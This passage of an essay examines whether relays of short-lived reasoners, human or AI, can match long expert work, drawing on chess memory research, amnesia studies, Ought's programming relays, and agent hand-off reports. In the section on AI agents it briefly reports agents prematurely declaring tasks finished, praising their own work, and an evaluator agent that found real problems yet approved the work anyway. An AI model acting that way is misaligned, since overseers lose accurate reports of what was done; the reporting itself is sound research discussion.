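Merton had 264 cases, and Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for more in citation records. They selected 12,564 influential papers that later authors tended to cite without citing the earlier work behind them. When several of these papers had displaced the same predecessor, they counted them as multiples. For example, they grouped Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA with one by Franklin and Gosling. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data, so papers in a group aren't always independent. The multiples also clustered more than Merton's model of independent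 discovery predicts. The citation study is therefore weaker evidence of inevitability than the documented cases.

The documented cases show that science could have done without Darwin, but not that it could have done without anyone who thought about species for years. Wallace had been interested in the question for more than a decade and had spent about eight years collecting specimens in the tropics. Merton cautioned that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely. There is even less evidence about workers who have only a day each.

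General relativity is a poor example of multiple discovery. Straumann quotes the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who said Einstein worked it out without simultaneous contributions from other researchers. Hilbert came close, but he started from Einstein's lectures.

### Longer training and serial time

The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that reaching the frontier of a field takes longer than it used to, because knowledge accumulates and each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He calls this the burden of knowledge. He found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their major contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Teams have also grown, as one would expect if people cope by learning narrower specialities and combining them.

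If the trend is real, it weakens the case for doing research with beginners. But funders and journals may have come to favour established researchers, which could explain part of the trend. Jones also describes learning that every human scientist has to repeat from the start, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it as often as necessary. The growth of teams supports the case for dividing work, because it shows that people can combine knowledge that no longer fits in one head. But team members have usually trained for many years, so this is weak evidence about how narrow a worker's knowledge can be.

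Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued more directly for long stretches of thought. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) imagined that the alignment problem takes 1,000 person-years to solve. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Although 1,000 people put in 1,000 person-years in a single year, the project would take 25 years even with unlimited staff.

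The numbers were only an illustration, but Soares did expect theoretical work to contain long pieces of this kind. He thought that a result like general relativity needs a researcher to withdraw for a few years and rebuild the concepts. He also argued that fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and that finding better ones can take a new generation, trained on the old ideas but young enough to abandon them.

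One commenter objected that all his examples came from mathematics or theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. The reply was that many engineers can help once somebody has worked out how to approach a problem, and that alignment had not reached that stage. The commenter had also argued that putting serial work first assumes someone knows how best to allocate researchers, and that this knowledge may come out of the parallel work.

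Einstein's history supports Soares in one respect. Nobody could have hired a team in 1907 to look for generally covariant equations for the metric, because the question did not exist until 1912. But Einstein argued with rivals and worked closely with Grossmann and Besso rather than withdrawing. Weinstein concludes that these exchanges enriched the theory considerably, though its basic framework remained Einstein's own. He also gave up his wrong definition of the gravitational field without waiting for a younger generation to correct it.

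The time a serial step takes also depends on the worker, so a chain of steps that took Einstein two years could take a faster reasoner much less. The order of the steps is harder to avoid, and some computations appear to require doing one step after another, however many workers are available.

### The path to a discovery and the path to understanding it

The first equation that Einstein tried with the Ricci tensor was

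*R*ᵢₖ = κ*T*ᵢₖ,

where *R*ᵢₖ is the Ricci tensor, *T*ᵢₖ describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant. In 1912 he had to work through the special case of weak gravity to find that the equation forces matter to have the same density everywhere. In November 1915 he ran into the problem again. A student today can find it in a few lines.

1. In any curved spacetime, the divergence of *R*ᵢₖ (roughly, its net outflow from each point) equals half the rate of change of *R*, a single number that summarises the curvature at a point. Mathematicians call this the contracted Bianchi identity.
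2. Conservation of energy and momentum requires the divergence of *T*ᵢₖ to be zero.
3. If the two sides of the equation are equal, their divergences are equal too, so *R* cannot change from place to place.
4. The equation also makes *R* proportional to *T*, which for ordinary slow-moving matter is essentially the density. So the density cannot change either.

The same identity supplies the remedy. Subtracting half of *R* times the metric *g*ᵢₖ cancels the unwanted part, and the equation becomes

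*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = κ*T*ᵢₖ.

This is a form of the final equation of general relativity, and it guarantees conservation without restricting matter. According to Straumann, Einstein did not yet know the identity when he published the final equation.

Students of general relativity don't see most of what Einstein went through, because someone has already picked the right question, rejected the *Entwurf* theory and found a tool that makes the answer look obvious. Those who have the necessary mathematics often learn general relativity in a course of a few months. Einstein wrote that, once the result is known, "any intelligent student can grasp it without too much trouble", and that only those who have lived through the years of searching can understand what they were like.

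So a discovery can take much longer to make than to understand afterwards. A group of short-context reasoners can share the work of making it, since adding workers shortens the searches and successive workers can take the serial steps if each can pick up where the last one stopped. But each worker has to understand the discovery for itself, and its context may be too short for that, just as Zhu's ten-minute scientists had no time to absorb the digest.

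Einstein's discovery of general relativity seems to have taken only a handful of steps that had to happen in sequence, which is encouraging for a relay of reasoners with short contexts. The amount of background learning needed is less encouraging, since Hilbert could take over the problem after a week of lectures but had already been a research mathematician for thirty years.

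## What years of study leave in an expert's memory

Hilbert heard Einstein lecture at Göttingen and wrote down field equations a few months later. A newcomer with perfect notes from the same lectures would almost certainly not have managed this. The notes would have contained everything Hilbert heard, so Hilbert must already have had in memory what the newcomer lacked. Psychologists have studied this kind of difference most closely in chess players, whose skill is easy to measure and whose whole problem fits on one board.

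### What a chess master sees in five seconds

In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* (Gobet, 2000) reports that de Groot was somewhat surprised to find that the best players did not look further ahead or consider more moves than weaker players. They started with better moves, whereas weaker players spent a lot of time analyzing bad ones. De Groot also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

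In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested this memory on a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds and tried to rebuild the position from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

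So the master did not have a better memory in general. This result came from only three players, and later experiments corrected it slightly. Gobet reports that masters keep a small lead on random boards, but they place only 5.5 of 25 pieces on average.

Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed the players and timed the pauses between pieces. When players copied a board that stayed in view, they usually placed the pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause in the memory task as a gap between chunks. Most of the master's chunks were familiar formations, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king. His first chunk on a middle-game board averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks,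 nearly eight against about five, which the theory did not predict. Chase and Simon suspected that he was combining chunks into larger structures, or working out from experience where the remaining pieces ought to be.

On their account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which leads to the chunk's contents in long-term memory. For example, a master who reads in a note that "White has castled kingside and not moved the three pawns in front of the king" knows where five pieces stand, while a beginner needs someone to list the five squares.

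A thorough note-writer could list everything an expert remembers, but the list would be very long. Hambrick (1998), summarising the research, reports an estimate that chess masters know as many as 100,000 configurations. Gobet says that under Chase and Simon's theory, learning one new chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate, a one-day worker who studied for eight hours without a break and forgot nothing would learn 3,600 chunks, less than 4% of 100,000.

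### Long-term memory used as working memory

*Functional cerebral reorganization*, an article on expertise and the brain, cites several experiments in which a distracting task between seeing the board and rebuilding it had almost no effect on experts. If masters kept the labels in short-term memory, the task should have erased them.

In 1995 K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a different explanation. Working memory is whatever keeps information ready for use during a task, and they argued that experts learn to use long-term memory for this, which they called long-term working memory. As Hambrick describes the theory, an expert connects each new piece of information to something they already know, and then needs to keep only a cue in mind to retrieve it.

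Two students trained until they could repeat more than 80 digits, when most people manage about seven. Both were athletes, and *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* explains that they remembered digits as running times. Someone who follows athletics can store 9-5-8 as Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds, and remembering the record then brings back all three digits. Gobet notes that this kind of skill typically works for only one type of material.

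Memorising positions is also not enough for playing chess. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) describes a woman with no experience of the game who learned to memorise and reconstruct chess positions in 50 hours, but the skill was no use for playing. A player has to store a position in a form that supports planning, which takes far longer to learn. *Long-Term Working Memory as an Alternative to Capacity Models of Working Memory* (Ericsson and Delaney, 1999) concludes that memory, knowledge and procedures are too tightly integrated in skilled people to treat as separate. Notes can record some of the knowledge, but a reader would have to build the rest through practice.

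Gobet objected that Ericsson and Kintsch's theory was too vague to test properly. He also thought it had trouble explaining experts' speed, since a master who replaces 25 pieces after a five-second look has had only a fifth of a second for each. He and Simon preferred template theory, in which experts store large patterns of perhaps a dozen pieces, with slots for the details that vary. In *Expert Memory*, Gobet compared four theories and found that template theory fitted the chess evidence best. But both sides agree that experts get new material into long-term memory quickly because of structures they built through long practice, which newcomers lack.

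The same structures can mislead experts. Delaney cites experiments in which familiar patterns kept chess masters from moving past their first analysis of a position, so workers without an expert's habits may sometimes find what an expert misses.

An expert who returns to a problem after an interruption is in effect taking over work from an earlier self. Delaney reports that even long and demanding interruptions disrupt chess players only slightly, presumably because the cues still lead to the same memories. A different person who takes over the work has the cues but not the memories.

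### Learning without remembering

Some people with brain injuries forget new experiences within minutes but can still reason and learn certain things through repetition. Their situation is roughly like that of a reasoner who starts each session with no memory of the last one.

Glisky, Schacter and Tulving (1986), in *Learning and retention of computer-related vocabulary in memory-impaired patients*, taught 30 computer terms to four patients. For half of the terms, the computer showed a definition, such as "programs that the computer carries out" for "software", and added letters of the term one at a time until the patient guessed it. On the next trial, it showed one letter fewer than the patient had needed. Patients took about two trials to do without each of the later letters, but more than eight to do without the first.

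After eight sessions, two patients could produce every term. The other two could produce about 70% of the terms learned with letter cues and 50% of those learned by plain repetition. People with normal memory learned everything in two to five sessions. The patients forgot little over the next six weeks, but when the researchers reworded the definitions, the patients produced only 44% of the words they had learned, against 63% for the comparison group, which had taken fewer lessons. Hunkin and Parkin (1995), in *The method of vanishing cues*, also found that memory-impaired people could learn a small computer vocabulary, though letter cues worked no better than rote learning.

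The same team moved on to simple programming in *Computer Learning by Memory-Impaired Patients* (1986). One of the four patients, C.H., could recall nothing for longer than a minute or two and remembered none of his more than 100 visits to the laboratory. All four worked through three lessons on a computer until they needed few hints or stopped improving.

| Lesson | Trials, patients' average | Trials, C.H. | Trials, comparison group's average |
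|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying and clearing text | 18.5 | 45 | 2.5 |
| Writing, running and storing a program | 38.8 | 55 | 7.5 |
| Retrieving and editing programs | 30.5 | 54 | 6.8 |

The patients still remembered most of this at least a month later, but only if the researchers asked in the right way. When asked "What goes before each instruction in a program?", a question from the lessons, they correctly answered "a number". When asked how to write a program, three of the four left the number out.

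The researchers then asked for a new four-line program to display the results of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing 8 and 2. The patients already knew how to do each calculation on the computer. None could write the program alone, and all needed almost an hour of prompting. Three of the four people in the comparison group finished in under five minutes. Glisky and colleagues called the patients' knowledge "hyperspecific". They speculated that the patients had learned a chain of responses, each triggered by a particular prompt, whereas other people build something more like a map, with many routes to each item.

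Rigid knowledge can still be useful. Glisky and Schacter (1987), in *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Organic Amnesia*, trained a severely amnesic patient for computer work. Their later overview, *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Patients with Organic Memory Disorders*, reports that what patients learn in the laboratory can carry over to a workplace.

The patients are only partly comparable to a reasoner who depends on notes. They wrote their new program with no hints on the screen, while a short-context reasoner can keep a manual open. Christiano's one-day author also remembers at noon what they read at nine, which C.H. could not do. But the patients had the advantage of building up habits over weeks of practice, while each new worker in a relay starts with none.

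The parallel is closer when someone knows a procedure but can't tell that it applies. The patients knew the command that would "protect a program" from accidental erasure, but only one of them thought of it when asked how to keep anyone from changing or deleting a program. A worker could similarly miss excellent notes filed under one heading when a problem is worded differently.

An external memory also takes skill to use. Glisky and colleagues chose computing because they hoped a computer could serve as an artificial memory for their patients. Earlier attempts with electronic memory aids had achieved little because patients couldn't learn to operate them.

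### Ramanujan and intuition

Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician, produced nearly 3,900 results in a short life and often could not explain how he had found them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu retells a story about a puzzle. A street has *n* houses, numbered from 1, where *n* is from 50 to 500. The house numbers on one side of house *x* have the same sum as those on the other side. The task is to find *n* and *x*.

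Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to mind.

Someone who works step by step can reach such an answer as follows.

1. The numbers to the left add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.
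2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into (2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1, so the fraction (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) must be very close to √2.
3. The continued fraction for √2 is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation.
4. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, the only solution in the required range.

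A group of short-lived workers could find these two numbers without any insight, by testing whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a perfect square for each of the 451 possible values of *n*. This would give them the answer for one street but not the rule for all streets. They could also look up the rule, because mathematicians had known since the eighteenth century that continued fractions solve equations of this type. The puzzle is therefore a weak example, and the completely new results are better ones.

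Zhu's argument was about results of that kind. Christiano wanted HCH to know at least as much as any AI system it supervises, and Zhu imagined a theorem-proving system that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that people can check such results in explicit steps, since mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of Ramanujan's claims. But he saw no reason to think explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions behind those claims. As far as he knew, no mathematician since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

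Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the same objection on a podcast, saying that "magic flashes of intuition" would be the hard cases for factored cognition. Harth responded to this version in *Intuition*, arguing that intuition is not a special way of thinking. Most people's brains produce the answer to 8 × 5, or the place where a ball will land, without showing any working. People use the word "intuition" for results they can't explain afterwards. They don't use it for these two cases, because they could easily explain the multiplication and catching a ball doesn't seem to need an explanation. A mathematician who feels sure of a conjecture may call it intuition until they find a proof, even though the proof is not what convinced them.

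On this view, nearly all thinking consists of hidden computations, which Harth called "primitives", a term he took from another researcher. However finely an HCH tree divides a question, each worker still has to use their own primitives to combine the answers from below. The tree cannot divide a primitive. It can help people acquire new ones, but this usually takes talent and many examples. Harth concluded that a tree of experts would start with a respectable set of primitives but be unable to add much to it.

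His analysis implies that the choice of worker matters, but it doesn't show that any particular result is out of reach. A computer scientist may know at once that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but someone who doesn't can work it out by repeated doubling. It is still unknown whether a similar chain of small steps could lead to Ramanujan's results, and how long it would be.

Wei Dai replied to Zhu that the chain might be extremely long. He guessed that HCH would have to work out how the theorem prover functions and then reproduce its reasoning. He found this plausible, but thought the number of steps HCH needs could grow faster than linearly with the number the prover takes, perhaps faster than any fixed power of it. Even if it grew only as the cube, understanding a computation of a million steps would take 10¹⁸ steps. HCH might first need a good theory of how confident to be in unproved mathematical statements,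 and then have to discover how the prover approximates that theory.

Another commenter suggested a weaker goal, in which the group labels a computation as problematic if the group can't understand it within a fixed multiple of the computation's length. This limits the work required, but the group might have to reject a prover that reasons like Ramanujan even when its theorems are true.

### What notes would have to replace

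A relay of newcomers would need substitutes for several things that an expert's memory supplies without being asked:

- Fast recognition. A master takes in most of a position in five seconds. A newcomer with a catalogue of formations has to compare the board with the entries, and can't use an index until they know what the formation is called.
- A sense of what is relevant. Delaney gives an example from physics, where a beginner notices that a problem has a pulley in it and an expert sees a problem about forces. The beginner will look up pulleys. Notes can say what to try first, but only in situations that the writer foresaw.
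- Links that nobody asked for. While Wiles was studying why one method had failed, he thought of an approach he had set aside three years earlier. In a store of notes, the page about the old approach would have stayed closed until somebody had a reason to open it.

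## Passing notes from one short-lived worker to the next

The simplest substitute for a long memory is a chain of workers. Each one reads the notes, adds to the work, updates the notes for the next worker and stops. Zhu assumed such a chain when he guessed that a scientist with a week could absorb all the earlier work in a day or two and still have time to add to it. Simple arithmetic shows how far a chain can get before reading takes up each worker's time.

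### The ceiling on a chain

Suppose each worker has *L* hours, and needs *r* hours to absorb what an earlier worker achieved in one hour. If the chain has done *K* hours of original work so far, the next worker spends *rK* hours catching up, which leaves

*L* − *rK*

hours for new work. This shrinks as *K* grows and reaches zero when *K* = *L*/*r*. Adding more workers can't take the chain past that point.

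If each worker lives for ten minutes and learns earlier findings in a tenth of the time they took to discover (*r* = 0.1), the first worker adds ten minutes of work. The second reads for one minute and adds nine, and the third reads for 1.9 minutes and adds 8.1. The total passes 50 minutes with the seventh worker and 90 with the twenty-second, but it never reaches 100. If each worker instead lasts for one 40-hour week, the limit is 400 hours, or ten weeks of work for one person.

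By this measure, Zhu's guess was quite optimistic about notes. A scientist works about 2,000 hours a year, so a chain of scientists with a week each can match a year of one scientist's work only if *r* is below 0.02. Reading a digest of that year in two working days implies an *r* of about 0.008. For a chain of scientists with ten minutes each to match one scientist's week, each would have to absorb an hour of earlier work in less than 15 seconds.

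The model comes from Slate Star Codex's *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), the short story about alchemists that Zhu had drawn on. A soldier asks the alchemists' guild to interrupt its studies for a few weeks to save a dying prince, and the guild refuses. To explain why, an alchemist describes an art whose students live for 70 years, learn earlier discoveries in a tenth of the time they took to make, and must master them all before adding more. The first student leaves 70 years of research. The second reads for seven years and works for 63, bringing the total to 133. The third brings it to about 190 (the story says 200, an arithmetic slip), and the total gradually approaches 700. After a lifetime of reading, the fiftieth student has about five months left for research and the hundredth has about a day, so a few weeks off would set the guild back by generations.

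The soldier and the alchemist discuss two ways to raise the limit. An editor could rewrite each master's notes so that students learn them twice as fast, which would double the limit to 1,400 years. But editors can only rewrite what they understand, so they run into the same limit as the students. The other way is specialisation, where one architect learns about walls and another about roofs, and neither has to read everything.

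| Conditions | Ceiling with ten-minute lives | Ceiling with 40-hour lives |
|---|---|---|
| Learning takes a tenth as long as discovery | 100 minutes | 400 hours |
| Better notes halve the learning time | 200 minutes | 800 hours |
| Better notes, and each worker needs only a fifth of them | 1,000 minutes | 4,000 hours |
| Original notes, plus five minutes to read the task itself | 50 minutes | 399 hours |

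The last row shows an amount of time that hardly matters to someone with a week but is half of what a ten-minute worker has. The ceiling disappears if the amount each worker has to read stops growing, as with Vaniver's simplex table, which stays the same size however many steps came before.

The model assumes that reading about an hour's work is as good as having done it. The story casts doubt on this, since the soldier knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but is not as good a general as Caesar. On the other hand, *r* can fall over time, because good notes leave out most of the dead ends.

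### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Between September and November 2018, a group working with Ought tested a chain of this kind. They recruited 103 programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers estimated that one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

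The first player saw only the problem, and had a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over both. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, over 288 turns, or about seven per problem. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

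If *r* had been 0.1 and nothing had gone wrong, a chain of seven would have done 52 minutes of work, enough to solve a good share of the problems. Catching up probably took longer than this value of *r* assumes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. If half an hour of progress takes ten minutes to absorb, *r* is a third, and the chain can't get past half an hour of progress.

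The longest chain had 41 players. They had to count numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program failed to record the first digit of each number as used, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was rarely enough for that.

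Other chains did better. After 13 attempts at one problem, the answer was off by only 0.00000001. On another, seven people steadily improved a math-heavy solution but didn't finish it. On one of the solved problems, the players built on each other's code and had the answer after three attempts.

The players developed useful tactics. They labelled their notes with square brackets and crossed things out so the next player could see what to skip. When a document got messy, some players spent their turn tidying it and writing down next steps. The participant who had struggled with the ten-page document made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

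A reader later suggested telling one player in every few to only organise the notes, much like the editors in the alchemist story. The participant replied that the players on at least one problem had come up with this themselves and written it into their document.

The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient than people working alone. They had made no rigorous comparison, and most relays stopped before reaching an answer, so nobody knows how long those would have taken. The players might also have improved with practice. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the failure came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. They had also spread the players thinly, since seven turns gave barely more than an hour, including all the reading, to problems that could take one person an hour and a half.

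### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Some work can accumulate even when nobody in the chain understands it. Researchers in Lille showed this in 2019 with a four-spoked wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. Each spoke has a movable weight. The wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axle, because that makes it easier to spin, and it gets a better start if they are off-centre in the right direction.

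The researchers arranged students in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and saw the previous student's last two settings with their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. The students then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The fifth students did no better on this test than the first.

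In another 14 chains, each student also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked and passed it on. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They then understood the effect of the weights' distance from the axle better than students who inherited no theory, but understood the effect of off-centre weights less well. Students who inherited a theory about off-centre weights showed the opposite pattern.

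With only two factors, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. In a problem with dozens of factors, a note that explains one and draws attention away from the rest could do real harm. Researchers working in relay might do better to pass on what they tried and what happened, and to mark their explanations as guesses.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) are more positive about theories in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people, all of whom passed on theories. The theories improved from the first person in a chain to the fourth, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were related to neither the quality of people's theories nor the speed of their wheels, so Högberg and colleagues argued that the test was flawed, because people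 had to compare wheels but had only practised building them. The last people in the chains wrote worse theories, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them. But since every chain passed on theories, the experiment can't show whether the theories made the wheels faster.

The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that chains of people accumulate improvements more readily with teaching or language, but that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough. Such copying requires a quick and reliable measure of success, such as the wheel's speed. Someone partway through developing a theory of gravity usually has no such measure.

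### How AI agents hand over their work

AI agents are language models that use tools, such as a code editor, to carry out long tasks. When a task outgrows the context window, they depend on hand-offs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes what happened when the company asked Claude to build a copy of claude.ai over many sessions.

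The agent often tried to build too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what the half-finished code was for, and spent a lot of time getting the basic program to work again. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes see that much of the work was done and declare the whole job finished.

Anthropic dealt with this by having the first session write a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and start a progress file. Each later session read the progress file and the history of changes to the code, worked on one feature, left the code in good order, and updated the progress file. The list kept later sessions from stopping early, and the tidy code reduced the time they needed to catch up.

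When the context window fills up, work commonly continues in one of two ways. In compaction, the model summarises the conversation and carries on from the summary. In a context reset, a fresh session starts from a structured hand-off document. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Resets fixed this problem, which compaction had not. The next model, Opus 4.5, hardly had the problem, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran it in one long session with compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained specifically to work across several context windows by compaction, over millions of tokens.

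The catch-up model also works with tokens instead of hours. If an agent has a window of one million tokens and its notes are a tenth as long as the work they describe, the notes fill the window after ten million tokens of work. Notes on a three-year apprenticeship of 44 million tokens would have to be about a fiftieth as long as the original to fit in the window, and would leave only 120,000 tokens for anything new.

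Summaries that short lose a lot, and how much this matters depends on the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives results for models using compaction on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The later models may also have been better at searching, so better summaries may not explain the whole difference. A more direct check is to have a model compact a text and then ask it about details of the original. Anthropic built a tutorial around such questions, using eight invented review articles totalling about 320,000 tokens.

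Letting a model write files for itself also helps. On a related test, a memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2%. The quality of the notes made a large difference when Anthropic had its models play a Pokémon video game. After 14,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. Its 31 files mostly recorded what other characters said, and two files about caterpillar Pokémon were nearly identical. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three of the game's badges and had ten files sorted into folders, including one of lessons from its own failures.

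Even a good note-writer has to decide what to leave out before knowing what later work will need. Wiles's two failed approaches posed this difficulty, because their important details became clear only years later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window, so the model can reread anything the notes left out. The model still needs pointers to know where in the log to look.

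### Small errors over many steps

A chain passes on mistakes as well as progress. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nobody corrects errors, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 steps it falls to about one in 22,000.

Anthropic's engineers used a second agent to catch mistakes, because agents tended to praise their own work. When the engineers asked for a program for making simple video games, a single agent produced one in which the game didn't work. A version with a planner and a separate evaluator produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. But the evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it would find real problems and then reason its way to approving the work anyway.

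*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting instead. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

They gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. In a separate analysis, answers longer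 than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

If each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one competing wrong answer, and errors are independent, the right answer wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999, accepting the first answer every time would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in a million moves. A margin of two gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a margin of three gives 99.9%. If errors were ten times as common, a margin of four would still give about 99%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

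The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The independence assumption mostly held, but one move took 18 rounds of voting. The steps also have to be small. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because independent answers rarely agree on a long sequence.

Voting could have helped the 41 programmers too. If several of them had independently written the function that contained the faulty line, comparing their versions would probably have exposed the error. But they would first have needed to split the program into functions small enough to write in ten minutes.

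Meyerson and colleagues had done the equivalent of that work in advance. They defined what counts as a step and supplied the strategy, which alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along and making the only other legal move. They also knew that a worker needs only the positions of the 20 discs and the last move, so the notes stayed short over a million moves, and catching up never became a problem.

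The paper distinguishes execution, carrying out a plan, from insight, coming up with one, and its experiment tested only execution. In early trials of a more general version, agents also voted on how to split a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. This method would be harder to apply to research. Two good summaries of a week's work won't match word for word, so somebody has to judge whether they agree. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most workers share. For example, Hilbert adopted Einstein's mistaken hole argument along with the rest of the problem, so a vote between the two of them would have confirmed it.

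## Pointers and shared workspaces for material too large to read

A chain of workers stalls when its notes grow too long for a worker to read at once. But a group can often use a large body of material without any one member reading it all. A librarian can send a thousand boxes of letters to a thousand readers without opening any of the boxes. Similarly, short-context reasoners can pass each other pointers to material they haven't read.

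Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* (2018) builds such a system one mechanism at a time. Each worker has 15 minutes and sees only a workspace, which holds a question, some notes and room for an answer.

### Sub-questions, pointers and saved states

A worker multiplying 351 by 5,019 can ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add the replies to get 1,761,669. Each workspace has a budget of calls, which keeps the tree of questions finite. A worker with 100 calls might give 40 to each copy, and if a copy uses only 25, it returns the other 15.

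If the worker's 15 minutes kept running while the copies worked, the whole tree would have to finish within 15 minutes. Ought preferred to stop the clock and let a new worker take over the workspace when the replies arrive. The new worker doesn't know what the first one was thinking, so good notes matter here too.

Workers who could only ask sub-questions couldn't find the alphabetically first word in a list of a million, because the question would be too long to read. Pointers solve this by letting the worker who asks put the list in square brackets, so that the recipient sees only "Which word in #1 comes first?" The recipient can pass #1 on unread or expand it. Suppose it expands to "the list whose first half is #2 and whose second half is #3". The recipient asks two copies for the first word in each half and compares the replies. After about 20 levels of halving, the lists have one word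 each, and no worker has had to compare more than two words.

The material behind a pointer never changes, so a worker who sorts a list creates a new list with a new label. Ought does this to keep the worker's job simple. The job is to return whatever most helps the person who asked. If workers could alter shared material, someone tidying a list could spoil the work of another worker elsewhere in the tree. To avoid that, they would have to know how everyone else was using the list.

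In the simplest tree, a copy is gone once it has replied. Christiano's strong HCH lets a worker keep a pointer to the copy and send it more messages. Suppose a copy has read a chapter and reported on it, and @2 labels its state at that moment. The worker can ask @2 whether the narrator seems honest, and gets a reply and a pointer to a new state, @3, which includes the question. The worker can also go back to @2 and ask something else, as if the first follow-up had never happened. This is useful if the first question was misleading, or if the worker wants two independent opinions.

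A computer can save a model's state this way, but not a person's, so for experiments with people, Ought suggested giving the old workspace to someone else and relying on it to put them in roughly the same frame of mind.

### Workspaces that stay open, and workers who never see the question

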